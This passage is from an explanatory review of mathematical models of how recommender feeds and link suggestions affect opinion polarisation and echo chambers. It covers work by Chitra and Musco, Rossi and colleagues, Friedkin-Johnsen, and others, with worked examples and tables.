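Pansanella and colleagues also applied the model to a real dispute among Italian Twitter users during EURO2020, over whether footballers should take the knee in support of Black Lives Matter. During the early matches, supporters and opponents were in separate echo chambers. By the later rounds, most of the same users had moved towards support. The researchers started the model from the first network, estimated a confidence threshold for each user, and set γ to 1.5. The simulation came closest to the later data when it included an outlet that favoured taking the knee. When the outlet opposed it, the other camp became less polarised, unlike in reality. This shows that a biased feed is compatible with a debate becoming less divided. But the researchers invented the outlet and chose its opinion, so the match is weak evidence that either the feed or the media caused the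 shift.

### One recommendation for everyone

A platform could also try to move opinion by showing everyone the same recommendation. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, analysed this case mathematically. Opinions run from −1 to +1, the platform wants everyone to reach +1, and u is the opinion in the recommendation. Each person combines the views of their contacts with their response to the recommendation:

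xᵢ(t+1) = a × (weighted average of i's contacts' opinions) + (1 − a) × u × exp(−α(u − xᵢ(t))²)

The number a sets the weight of social contacts. The exponential is 1 when the recommendation matches the person's opinion and falls smoothly towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A larger α makes people reject recommendations at shorter distances, so the term works as a gradual form of bounded confidence.

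When α = 4 and u is below about 0.78, the only opinion everyone can settle on is u. Above that value, there is a second stable consensus near the middle of the scale, and the starting opinions determine which of the two a population reaches. The table shows where people end up if they all start with the same opinion.

| Recommendation u | Everyone starts at 0.4 | Everyone starts at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
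| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

A stronger push can therefore leave people further from the target than a weaker one, and even further away than where they started. They move away because a rejected recommendation contributes a value close to 0, the neutral position, so rejecting a message makes people more neutral. With a = 0.5, a population that agrees on 0.4 and sees a recommendation of 0.9 moves down to about 0.37 in one round. In Deffuant's model, an opinion that is too distant leaves the person's own opinion unchanged, so a push that was too strong would have no effect.

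Personalised recommendations avoid the problem. Grünter and colleagues proved that the fastest way to bring everyone to +1 is to show each person the opinion that raises theirs the most at that moment. With α = 4, someone at 0 sees a recommendation of about 0.35, someone at 0.5 sees one of about 0.68, and someone at 0.9 sees +1 itself. This works from any starting point, provided the platform does not overestimate how open people are. If it is unsure, it can assume the narrowest plausible range of acceptance, though progress will be slower.

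Everyone ends in agreement in this model, so no echo chamber forms. The risk is manipulation, because a personalised feed can lead a whole population to an extreme that a single message to everyone might never reach. In contrast, the biased feed studied by Pansanella and colleagues weakened propaganda. That feed only matched people with similar views, whereas the one here steers them towards a target opinion.

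### A recommender that looks at the user's social circle

In the models so far, the recommender uses only the user's own opinion. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, proposed a recommender that averages the opinions of the user and of everyone who can influence them through at most d links in the network. It then offers the five content creators whose opinions are closest to that average, and the user picks one, most often the one closest to their own view.

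Suppose a user at 0.8 has three contacts, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The recommender looks for creators near 0.8 when d = 0, and near 0.5, the average of the four opinions, when d = 1. The users are partly stubborn, and the creators shift their content towards their audience's opinions, so the feedback loop affects what creators produce as well as what users think.

In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators when d = 0, and the clusters became sharper over time. When d = 6, users clustered much less but received content much further from their own views. The best compromise was d = 3, where clustering fell sharply and satisfaction stayed high. Schüepp and colleagues also ran the model on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, but they had to invent the users' opinions, and they gave similar opinions to people in the same community.

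The proposal works only if some of the links around a user lead to people with different views. If everyone within three links agrees, the average is the user's own opinion and the recommendations do not change. In the 600-user network, people with similar opinions were more likely to be linked, but an average of 11 people directly influenced each user, so three links could reach a large part of the population.

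The model also measures satisfaction narrowly, counting only the distance between a user's opinion and the content they choose, and a drop in satisfaction has no consequences. Users always pick one of the five creators and give that choice some weight. They never scroll past or leave for a platform whose content is closer to their opinions. On a live platform that tried d = 3, users could do both, which might weaken the effect.

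### Recommending whom to follow

Platforms also suggest accounts to follow, which changes the network, and the network's structure can affect whether echo chambers form. Perra and Rocha found that a similarity filter could produce echo chambers even when two opinions were equally common, if contacts were clustered. In a clustered network, a person's friends tend to know each other.

Suggestions such as Facebook's "People you may know" rely partly on shared contacts. Santos, Lelkes and Levin studied this rule in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021). Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, include the same rule as a special case of their own model and set it out in full. In each round, every user gains one recommended contact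 and drops one existing contact at random. The chance of a recommendation is proportional to

(number of shared contacts + a little noise)^η

where η sets how strongly the recommender favours shared contacts. If three candidates share 10, 5 and 1 contacts with the user, and the noise is negligible, η = 1 gives them chances of about 63, 31 and 6 per cent. With η = 3, the chances are about 89, 11 and 0.1 per cent.

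The population can divide even though the recommender ignores opinions. Groups of people with many shared contacts become more tightly connected and lose their links to the rest, and each group then develops its own opinion. Santos and colleagues call the result "inadvertent echo chambers", because nobody in the model is trying to avoid disagreement. They also found that connecting people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate in populations where some people move towards the views of opponents they meet and others move away from them.

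How extreme the groups become depends on the opinion rule. Dantas Franco and colleagues use

xᵢ(t+1) = 0.99 xᵢ(t) + 0.1 × (average of tanh(0.3 xⱼ(t)) over i's contacts)

The function tanh rises from −1 to +1 in an S-shape, which limits how much influence an extreme contact can have. The factor 0.99 makes people's opinions slowly return to 0 if nobody around them cares about the issue. Opinions can range from −10 to +10. If all of a person's contacts share their opinion, even a mild one grows to about 9.95.

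In this model, agreement makes people more extreme, whereas under DeGroot's or Deffuant's rule a like-minded group settles within its original range of opinions. Even with random recommendations, the whole population moves to the same side, either positive or negative, instead of becoming moderate. Recommendations that favour like-minded people let separate groups move to opposite sides. The network rule therefore causes the separation, while most of the extremism comes from the opinion rule.

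*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) found a similar separation with a simpler opinion rule. In its adaptive voter model, people hold one of two opinions and can change both their opinions and their contacts. The network tended to split in two when people could connect with anyone who shared their opinion. Limiting their choice to friends of friends increased polarisation and broke the network into many small parts, because people in small groups could not reconnect with others who shared their opinion.

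### Combining shared contacts with shared opinions

Real platforms use shared interests as well as shared contacts. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore gave the recommender a mixture of the two:

chance of recommending j to i = ρ × (opinion similarity) + (1 − ρ) × (similarity of contacts)

When ρ = 0, only shared contacts count, and when ρ = 1, only opinions count. Opinion similarity falls with distance in nearly the same way as in Sîrbu's rule, with the exponent β in place of γ.

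When β and η were equal, recommendations based on opinion similarity and those based on shared contacts both polarised the population once they were strong enough. Opinion similarity did so from an exponent of about 1, while shared contacts needed a higher exponent. Recommendations based mainly on opinions produced two groups of about the same size with no links between them, while those based mainly on shared contacts produced one large group and many small opposing ones.

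A mixture gave the mildest outcome, in which the two camps stayed connected and held less extreme opinions. This happened with strong opinion similarity, a weak preference for shared contacts and ρ between about 0.5 and 0.75. Above that range the camps separated again, and below it the whole population moved to one side. This result is compatible with the 2021 finding that shared contacts cause division, because that study compared them with random links, which kept the network whole. Here the alternative was opinion matching, which split the network, and shared contacts helped to hold it together.

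Opinions were least extreme when η was below 0.4, where the preference for shared contacts almost disappears. With η = 0.2, a candidate with ten shared contacts is only about 1.6 times as likely to appear as a candidate with one. Much of the benefit may therefore come from recommendations that are close to random, which connect the camps because they depend little on either contacts or opinions. Dantas Franco and colleagues acknowledge that platforms are unlikely to adopt a fully random recommender, because users want useful suggestions.

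### When the network divides before opinions do

In these network models, users drop contacts at random, but in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) they drop people they disagree with. The model has 500 users, who each follow an average of 15 others and see posts from those accounts along with some recommended posts. A user's opinion moves towards the average of the posts within the confidence threshold. With a certain probability, the user also unfollows an account whose post was outside the threshold and instead follows the author of a recommended post within it.

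The researchers compared a recommender that selects posts with opinions closest to the user's own with one that selects posts by people who share many contacts with the user. They measured segregation (how far users follow only people they agree with) separately from polarisation (how far the population's opinions have split into distinct groups). Polarisation comes first if users change their minds quickly, and opinions divide into camps while the network still connects them. Segregation comes first if users change their minds slowly but quickly replace the accounts they follow, and the network divides while opinions are still spread out.

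Both sequences appeared even with random recommendations, so the users' own speeds matter a great deal. But when the two speeds were similar, the opinion-based recommender pushed the population towards segregation first. In the runs where that happened, users replaced accounts 33 per cent earlier than with the recommender based on shared contacts, and the final network had 54 per cent more closed triads, in which one user follows two others and one of those also follows the other. A survey of opinions early in such a run would find little polarisation, even though users were already losing the links that could have moderated their views.

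The opinion-based recommender had an advantage among populations that eventually agreed: it tended to avoid the temporary phase of strong polarisation that many others went through. Without reposting, populations that segregated first almost always reached consensus, but with it, a substantial share stayed polarised. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reposts from further away unsettle the gradual convergence and leave people stuck in local groups. Reposting also increased the number of account changes by 36 per cent, as users may unfollow someone they agree with for reposting an opinion they reject.

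Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.45 on a scale from −1 to +1 (0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1) because populations usually split in two at that value but can still agree. They therefore compare ways of reaching a split that is likely anyway, and do not test whether a recommender can divide people who would otherwise have agreed.

The sequence also depends on users readily replacing accounts they disagree with with accounts from the feed that they agree with. Real users may be slower to unfollow. In an experiment on X, users kept following accounts that the ranked feed had led them to follow. If people add accounts more readily than they drop them, old links to the other side would last longer than in the model, but a feed that suggested one-sided accounts would also have a lasting effect.

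## Stubborn users and feeds that strengthen some ties over others

A feed can influence opinions without changing whom people meet or follow, by showing a user more of one friend's posts and fewer of another's. Under DeGroot's averaging, this only delays agreement, but if people are stubborn, it changes their final opinions.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, assumed that whatever formed a person's first opinion, such as individual or group characteristics, keeps influencing that person in every later round. Each person therefore has a fixed innate opinion s and an expressed opinion x, which changes:

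xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ × (weighted average of the expressed opinions i hears) + (1 − λᵢ) × sᵢ

The number λᵢ, between 0 and 1, is person i's susceptibility to influence. If everyone has λ = 1, innate opinions have no effect and the model reduces to DeGroot's. A person with λ = 0 never changes their opinion, like the media outlets in Pansanella and colleagues' model of a biased feed. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) explains that opinions always settle if at least one person is somewhat stubborn and everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through a chain of other people.

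Most studies of feeds use a simpler version. Each pair of connected users has a tie with a weight w, which represents how much they see of each other and is the same in both directions. The innate opinion always has a weight of 1:

zᵢ = (sᵢ + sum of wᵢⱼzⱼ over i's contacts) / (1 + sum of wᵢⱼ)

Here z is the expressed opinion. Suppose two people have innate opinions of +1 and −1 and a tie of weight 1. In each round, both average their own innate opinion with the other's latest expressed opinion. The first round brings both to 0, and in the second their innate opinions pull them back to +0.5 and −0.5. The first person's opinion then moves to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125, converging to 1/3.

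The end point follows from symmetry. If the first person settles at z, the second settles at −z, so z = (1 − wz)/(1 + w), which gives

z = 1/(1 + 2w)

They settle at ±1/3 when w = 1 and at ±1/2 when w = 0.5, so halving the weight of the tie leaves them permanently further apart.

For a whole network, the settled opinions are

z = (L + I)⁻¹s

In this formula, s is the list of everyone's innate opinions. L, the Laplacian, is a table with one row and one column per person. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of that person's ties, and every other entry is minus the weight of the tie between the two people. Adding I, the identity matrix, increases each diagonal entry by 1, the weight each person gives their innate opinion. For the two people with w = 1, L + I has the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and its inverse has the rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). The first person's settled opinion is therefore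 two-thirds of their own innate opinion plus one-third of the other's, or 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

In any network, the entries in each row of the inverse are non-negative and add up to 1, so every settled opinion is a weighted average of innate opinions, including those of people who influence a user only through others. Nobody can therefore end up more extreme than the most extreme innate opinion. Complete consensus is impossible unless all innate opinions are equal. Settled opinions usually spread along the scale, whereas bounded-confidence models produce separate clusters of identical opinions.

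### Experiments with small groups

In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen knew of no research programme that had tested such predictions. They later ran experiments themselves, and in *Assessing the Model* (2011) they compared the model with the opinions that people in groups of two, three and four reported before and after discussing an issue. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) concludes that their model, unlike many opinion models, has experimental support for small and medium-sized groups.

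A later experiment on stubbornness, reported in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016), had 30 small groups deal with 15 issues in a row. On each issue, members chose between a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a low payoff. A member's opinion was the lowest level of confidence, between 0 and 1, at which they would take the risk. Members who had swayed the group on earlier issues became more closed to influence on later ones, while those who had not became more open, and this effect grew over the sequence. Stubbornness may therefore depend on a person's experience in a group, whereas most models of feeds treat it as fixed.

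These experiments give the model better support than most of its rivals have. But *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) points out that researchers have rarely used experimental data to test opinion models, partly because real interactions are hard to reproduce under controlled conditions. A few people deliberating together also differ from a user scrolling past strangers' posts. The experiments support the idea that people keep part of their first opinion, but they do not show how much weight users give to a post in their feed.

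### A recommender that reduces disagreement

Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, added a recommender, which they call the network administrator, to the simpler version of the model. Its goal is to show users content they agree with, on the assumption that this increases engagement. In each round, users' opinions first settle on the current network. The administrator then changes the tie weights to minimise disagreement, which is the sum over all ties of

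wᵢⱼ × (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

A tie adds a lot to this sum if the two people hold opposing views and nothing if they agree. After the change, opinions settle again, and the process repeats.

The administrator must keep each user's total tie weight the same, since they could otherwise remove all disagreement by disconnecting everyone. A budget b also caps the overall change, so the square root of the sum of squared changes in weight may be at most b times the square root of the sum of squared original weights. If all ties start with equal weight, a budget of 0.5 is enough to change every tie's weight by half, or to delete one tie in eight and double the weight of another one in eight.

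The example of two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 shows what happens when the administrator weakens a tie. Chitra and Musco define polarisation as the sum, rather than the average, of squared distances from the mean opinion. Internal conflict is the sum of squared distances between each person's expressed and innate opinions.

| Tie weight | Settled opinions | Polarisation | Disagreement | Internal conflict |
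|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | ±0.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 1.39 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

When the administrator cuts the tie's weight from 1 to 0.5, disagreement at first halves to 0.22, because the opinions are still ±0.33. But each person now has less influence on the other, so both drift back towards their innate opinions, and disagreement rises to 0.50, higher than at the start. The administrator responds by weakening the tie again. Disagreement falls below its original level only once the weight is under 0.25, and by then polarisation has quadrupled.

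This example breaks the rule that each user's total tie weight must stay the same. Giving each person an ally with the same innate opinion fixes this, because the administrator can then move weight from ties between opponents to ties between allies. Allies already agree, so the extra weight doesn't change their opinions, and everyone settles at the same values as in the table.

The same trade-off holds in any network. Once opinions have settled, polarisation plus twice the disagreement plus internal conflict always equals the polarisation of the innate opinions. In the table, this total is 2 in every row, apart from rounding. Chitra and Musco also show that users' averaging minimises the sum of disagreement and internal conflict. The administrator reduces disagreement without changing internal conflict until users respond, so this sum never rises from one round to the next. Because the total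 is fixed, polarisation plus disagreement rises by as much as this sum falls. If disagreement falls from one round to the next, polarisation must therefore rise by at least as much.

Chitra and Musco tried this on two real networks. One has 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi legislative assembly election, with 3,638 ties that represent interactions between them. The other has 556 users of a Reddit politics forum and 8,969 ties. Two Reddit users are tied if they both posted in at least two of the same other forums, so a tie does not show that either read the other's posts.

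With a budget of 0.5, polarisation rose to about 700 times its original level on Reddit and about 60 times on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose at budgets below 0.7, so the administrator failed at its goal of reducing disagreement, as in the second row of the table.

### Fragile consensus

Chitra and Musco explain these large increases with a theorem about networks that contain two communities of equal size. Everyone in one community has an innate opinion of +1, and everyone in the other has −1. Two people have a tie with probability p if they are in the same community and probability q, which is at most p, if they are not. Every tie has weight 1.

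The calculation is simplest in an averaged network, where every possible tie exists but has a weight equal to its probability. Let m be the average number of ties each person has to the other side. Everyone on one side settles at the same opinion z, and everyone on the other side settles at −z. Ties within a community link people who already agree, so they have no effect, and each person is in the same position as someone in the two-person example with w = m. Their opinion is 1/(2m + 1), and polarisation per person is

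1/(2m + 1)²

| Ties to the other side, m | Settled opinions | Polarisation per person | Compared with m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.0023 | 1 |
| 5 | ±0.09 | 0.0083 | 3.6 times |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 49 times |

Chitra and Musco call the state in the first row a fragile consensus. Opinions are close together, but only because of the ties between the communities, which may be a small part of the network. If each person has 90 ties within their own community and 10 to the other, removing nine of those 10, or 9% of all ties, raises polarisation 49-fold. The administrator can choose which ties between the communities to remove at random and get the same effect.

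The word "fragile" can also mislead. Those nine ties are nine-tenths of a person's contact with the other side, and losing them moves expressed opinions from about ±0.05 to ±0.33, which is still only a third as extreme as people's innate opinions. Removing one of the ten ties raises polarisation by 22 per cent.

The theorem shows that when ties form at random, polarisation follows the same formula up to constant factors, with a probability of at least 97 per cent in sufficiently large networks. This requires people to have, on average, at least one tie to the other side and enough ties within their own community. With m = 10 and ties across communities less than half as likely as ties within them, the constants in the proof allow any polarisation per person from about 0.0003 to 0.04. The theorem therefore establishes how polarisation changes in large networks as ties to the other side disappear,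 but not how large it will be in a particular network.

### How much opinions moved on Reddit and Twitter

A 700-fold increase can still be small if polarisation starts close to zero. *Towards Consensus* (Rácz and Rigobon, 2022) used the same two networks and reported that polarisation before any change, summed over all users, was 0.0053 for Reddit and 0.1664 for Twitter. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, the typical user was therefore about 0.003 from the average opinion on Reddit and 0.017 on Twitter.

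If Chitra and Musco's networks started from equivalent levels, their results correspond roughly to the following changes.

| Network | Rise in polarisation | Typical distance from the average before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | About 700 times | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Twitter | About 60 times | 0.017 | 0.13 |

The largest possible distance on this scale is 0.5, which occurs when half the users are at 0 and half at 1. The administrator's effect is moderate, and users in both networks remain much closer to consensus than to complete division. Chitra and Musco describe the Twitter network as more resilient because its polarisation rose by a smaller factor, but by this estimate Twitter users end up further apart than Reddit users.

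The starting levels are low partly because innate opinions have a fixed weight of 1. The average Reddit user in the data has about 32 ties, so their innate opinion counts for only about 3 per cent of what they express. A user with more ties is automatically less stubborn. Users in a well-connected network therefore come close to agreeing, whatever their innate opinions are.

The innate opinions themselves are also uncertain. Nobody asked these users what they would think without any social influence. Software rated the sentiment of their posts, Chitra and Musco averaged each user's ratings to obtain an expressed opinion, and they then ran the model backwards:

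sᵢ = zᵢ + sum of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ) over i's contacts

This calculation magnifies small differences between users' sentiment scores. If a Reddit user scores 0.2 and all 32 of their contacts score 0.15, the formula gives an innate opinion of 0.2 + 32 × 0.05 = 1.8. The scale ends at 1, so Chitra and Musco set such values to 1. A 0.05 difference in scores, which could easily be an error, thus gives a mildly positive user the most extreme innate opinion possible. Once a value has been cut off at 1, the model no longer reproduces the opinions the researchers started from. They describe the results as rough estimates.

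Rácz and Rigobon's figures suggest that innate opinions in the Reddit and Twitter networks have little to do with who is connected to whom. They measured how similar the innate opinions of connected people were, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no relationship. They found −0.007 for Reddit and 0.023 for Twitter, compared with 0.81 for a network of American political blogs. Contacts in real political communities usually have at least somewhat similar opinions, as Luan and colleagues found in their data. If much of the variation in innate opinions is measurement error, the administrator in the simulation is partly separating people based on noise.

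Another weakness of the model is that the administrator's goal equates engagement with agreement. X's feed also rewards replies, which can come from opponents. A recommender that favoured replies might therefore strengthen ties between opponents, which in this model would usually bring their opinions closer.

### A small change to the recommender's goal

Chitra and Musco also tested a remedy, adding a penalty to the administrator's goal equal to 0.2 times the sum of all squared tie weights. Each user's total weight is fixed, so the penalty is lowest when that weight is spread evenly. For example, a user with four ties of weight 1 adds 4 to the sum, but would add 8 if the administrator deleted two of the ties and doubled the other two. The administrator therefore has a reason to make small changes to many ties instead of concentrating a user's attention on a few like-minded people.

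With the penalty, polarisation rose by at most 4 per cent in either network, whatever the budget, and disagreement rose by at most 5 per cent. Chitra and Musco therefore conclude that a platform could avoid the filter bubble with little loss to its own objective.

However, the administrator's objective was to reduce disagreement, and it did not do so with the penalty. A platform that already profits from filtering would have to give up that gain as well as accept the 5 per cent. The remedy may also work because users' opinions are almost identical. Removing a tie between two such users reduces disagreement only slightly, so even a modest penalty can outweigh the benefit of filtering. The same penalty could have less effect in a network with large differences of opinion, such as the political blogs.

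### When stubborn people increase polarisation

Chitra and Musco gave every innate opinion the same weight. Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2024), in *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?*, let that weight, k, differ between people. If two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 have the same k and are joined by a tie of weight w, their opinions settle at ±k/(k + 2w). Doubling both people's stubbornness, k, has the same effect on their opinions as halving w.

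Shirzadi and Zehmakan proved that if everyone is equally stubborn, more stubbornness always increases the sum of polarisation and disagreement. They used the sum because reducing one often increases the other. But when stubbornness differs between people, making some of them more stubborn can reduce the sum. They proved this for people whose innate opinion is neutral (0), provided the average opinion is also 0.

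Suppose three people have innate opinions of −1, +1 and 0. The person at +1 has a tie of weight 1 to each of the other two, who have no tie to each other. If everyone has stubbornness k = 1, they settle at −0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. If the neutral person becomes so stubborn that they never move, the others settle at −0.4 and 0.2, and polarisation plus disagreement falls from 0.625 to about 0.587. The neutral person no longer drifts towards the person at +1, and so pulls that person closer to the middle.

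In simulations on real networks, making a randomly chosen user more stubborn usually increased the sum of polarisation and disagreement. But in a close-knit community whose members all leaned the same way, making someone with an opposing opinion more stubborn sometimes reduced the sum, because that person did not give in to the community.

### One-way ties and influential users

Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues (2022) proved in *Dynamics of opinion polarization* that, in the simpler version of the model, where ties have equal weight in both directions, settled opinions are never more polarised than innate ones. This holds for any rearrangement of the ties that keeps those weights equal. It limits what Chitra and Musco's results can mean, because the administrator can only undo the moderating effect that people have on each other, not create differences that were absent from their innate opinions.

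Two-way ties suit Facebook friendships better than X, where people follow accounts that do not follow them back. The general version of the model allows one-way ties and varying susceptibility, and polarisation can then exceed its innate level. Suppose ten people have opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. One influential user has an innate opinion of 1 and never changes it, and the other nine have innate opinions of 0. Five of the nine are also fully stubborn. The remaining four follow only the influential user and give their own innate opinions no weight, so they move to 1. The population is then split evenly between 0 and 1, and the variance has risen from 0.09 to 0.25, the maximum on this scale.

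Such cases need a particular arrangement of opinions and ties. Biondi and colleagues tested the general version on two real networks, a karate club with 34 members and a group of 1,519 Facebook users, using invented opinions and susceptibilities. When they drew innate opinions at random, the spread of opinions shrank in every setting. It grew only for some sets of innate opinions chosen to make people's opinions more extreme. In both networks, this happened when the best-connected users were also the most stubborn.

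They also found that highly susceptible people make polarisation easier, while fully stubborn people have no consistent effect. But much depends on the definition of polarisation. Some of their measures are based on how far opinions are from neutral, so a population that moves together to one extreme counts as polarised even though everyone agrees.

### Adding ties between people who disagree

If removing ties between opponents divides people, adding such ties might bring them together. Rácz and Rigobon tested this by letting a planner add ties to a network until each user had gained one on average. They compared adding ties at random with joining, at each step, the two people whose expressed opinions were furthest apart. Their third network consists of 1,222 American political blogs from around the 2004 elections, with innate opinions of 0 for conservative blogs and 1 for liberal ones.

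| Network | Polarisation before | After adding random ties | After connecting the people furthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.022 |
| Reddit | 0.0053 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 |
| Political blogs | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |

The blogs are the most informative case because they form two real camps and are polarised enough to matter. When the planner added 611 ties to the existing 16,717, an increase of less than 4 per cent, polarisation fell by more than three-quarters. Networks can therefore be as sensitive to gaining a few links between camps as to losing them.

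Connecting people does not always reduce polarisation, though. Rácz and Rigobon give an example of three people with innate opinions of 0, 0.4 and 1. If only the first and third are tied, with weight 1, the opinions settle at 0.33, 0.4 and 0.67. Adding a tie of the same weight between the first and second changes these to 0.35, 0.375 and 0.675. Polarisation rises from 0.062 to 0.065 because the new tie pulls the second person, who is nearest the average, away from it. Disagreement falls from 0.111 to 0.106, so the sum of the two still goes down. According to Shirzadi and Zehmakan, earlier work had proved that an extra tie always reduces this sum.

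The ties that help the planner most are the ones that Chitra and Musco's administrator would weaken. Rácz and Rigobon note that such ties are uncomfortable for the people involved, so both users and platforms may have reasons to avoid them. Their results also depend on the assumption that contact always draws people's opinions closer together. They cite experiments in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, and suggest that a planner might connect only people whose opinions are close enough to attract each other. This would combine stubbornness with a form of bounded confidence.

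Polarisation does not require an administrator. In *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics*, Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023) proposed what they call a highly stylised model, where users' opinions determine which ties form and disappear, and these ties in turn change opinions. According to Rácz and Rigobon's summary, confirmation bias and people's habit of connecting with friends of their friends were both critical for polarisation.

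## Feeds that learn from clicks, likes and shares

In most of the models so far, the recommender has access to everyone's exact opinion. A real platform has only a record of what people clicked, liked and shared, which it uses to get more of the same reactions. As a result, the recommender can misjudge a user's opinion and, by acting on the mistake, shift that opinion until it matches the estimate. People who react often also gain influence over what others see.

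### One user and one recommender

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, reduced the loop to one user and one news site. In each round, the site shows an article that is either for (+1) or against (−1) some position, such as a view on immigration. The user's opinion x lies between −1 and +1 and changes according to

x(t+1) = a × s + b × x(t) + c × p(t)

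Here s is the user's innate opinion, p is the article's position, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. This is a Friedkin-Johnsen update with articles in place of other people. The user clicks on an article with probability (1 + x × p)/2, so a user with opinion x = 0.3 clicks on 65 per cent of articles in favour and 35 per cent of articles against.

Every headline shown shifts this user's opinion, whether or not the user clicks on it. Clicks matter only because the recommender learns from them. Rossi and colleagues chose this rule partly to isolate the recommender's effect, since any bias in the user's opinion must then come from the selection of articles. They call the assumption conservative because they expect a user influenced only by clicked articles to become even more biased.

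The recommender first shows one article from each side, in random order. After that, it calculates what share of each side's articles the user has clicked. It shows the side with the higher share with probability 1 − r and the other side with probability r. If the shares are equal, it chooses a side at random. The exploration rate r lets the recommender detect changes in the user's preferences. With r = 0.5, the feed is random.

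Rossi and colleagues simulated a user with a = c = 0.15, b = 0.70 and an innate opinion of 0.3, with r = 0.05. By the rules above, when shown the first two articles, the user has a 41 per cent chance of clicking only the one for the position, a 13 per cent chance of clicking only the one against it, and a 46 per cent chance of clicking both or neither.

Suppose the recommender comes to favour articles for the position. Then 95 per cent of articles are at +1 and 5 per cent at −1, an average of 0.9. The opinion settles, apart from small fluctuations, where the update leaves it unchanged:

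x = 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.70x + 0.15 × 0.9

which gives x = 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. If the recommender favours the other side, the average article is −0.9 and the opinion settles at −0.3.

| Feed | Average article | Settled opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for | +0.9 | 0.6 | 77% |
| Mostly against | −0.9 | −0.3 | 63.5% |
| Random | 0 | 0.15 | 50% |

On the second path, a user who mildly supported the position ends up mildly opposing it. The platform cannot detect the mistake from the click record, because a user at −0.3 really does click more often on articles against the position. The platform also gets fewer clicks than it would have on the first path. Some simulated runs started with mostly opposing articles and later switched, but others never did.

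Both paths are possible only if the innate opinion lies between −(c/a)(1 − 2r) and +(c/a)(1 − 2r). In this case the limits are ±0.9, so nearly anyone could end up on either side. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the limits narrow to ±0.45, because a more stubborn user's opinion is easier to infer correctly.

Rossi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 21 innate opinions, and the results clustered around the two predicted values. People who start with identical opinions can therefore end up on opposite sides. In Chitra and Musco's model, by contrast, the administrator could only bring out differences that already existed in people's innate opinions.

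How polarising the feed appears depends on the comparison. The user at 0.6 is twice as extreme as their innate opinion, while the user at −0.3 has changed sides without becoming more extreme. A random feed makes the same user more moderate because it shows both extremes equally often. All three results are weighted averages of the innate opinion and the average article, so someone with an innate opinion above 0.9 would become slightly less extreme even on a feed that favours their side.

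### The price of extra clicks

A platform could reduce the effect on opinions by adding randomness. Rossi and colleagues worked out what this costs. They define the opinion distortion, D, as the settled opinion minus the opinion under a random feed. The click gain, G, is the click rate minus the 50 per cent that a random feed earns. The two are linked by

G = (a/2c) × s × D + ((a + c)/2c) × D²

The exploration rate r does not appear in this formula, so the curve relating click gain to opinion distortion depends only on the user. Changing r moves the platform along this curve, so on a given path it can raise the click gain only if it also distorts the opinion more. For the user above, the formula becomes G = 0.15D + D². On the first path D is 0.45, so G is 0.27.

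| Exploration rate r | First path: opinion | First path: clicks | Second path: opinion | Second path: clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 72% | −0.25 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 63.5% | −0.15 | 54.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 54.5% | Not sustainable | – |
| 0.50 (random) | 0.15 | 50% | Not sustainable | – |

Because the formula contains D², extra clicks fall faster than distortion. When r rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the platform loses half its extra clicks on the first path but still causes two-thirds of the distortion. At r = 0.35 and above, randomness also prevents this user from getting stuck on the wrong side, because the few extra opposing articles no longer outweigh the innate opinion.

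Other models of learning recommenders show a similar trade-off. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a standard trial-and-error algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed, although its own recommendations change them. Under some conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population likes, but versions that rely more heavily on what worked before can polarise users' preferences. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes two groups whose opinions differ slightly at the start. The feedback loop widens the gap and pushes people towards the extremes. A more diverse feed limits both effects but reduces engagement somewhat.

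### One feed for a connected group

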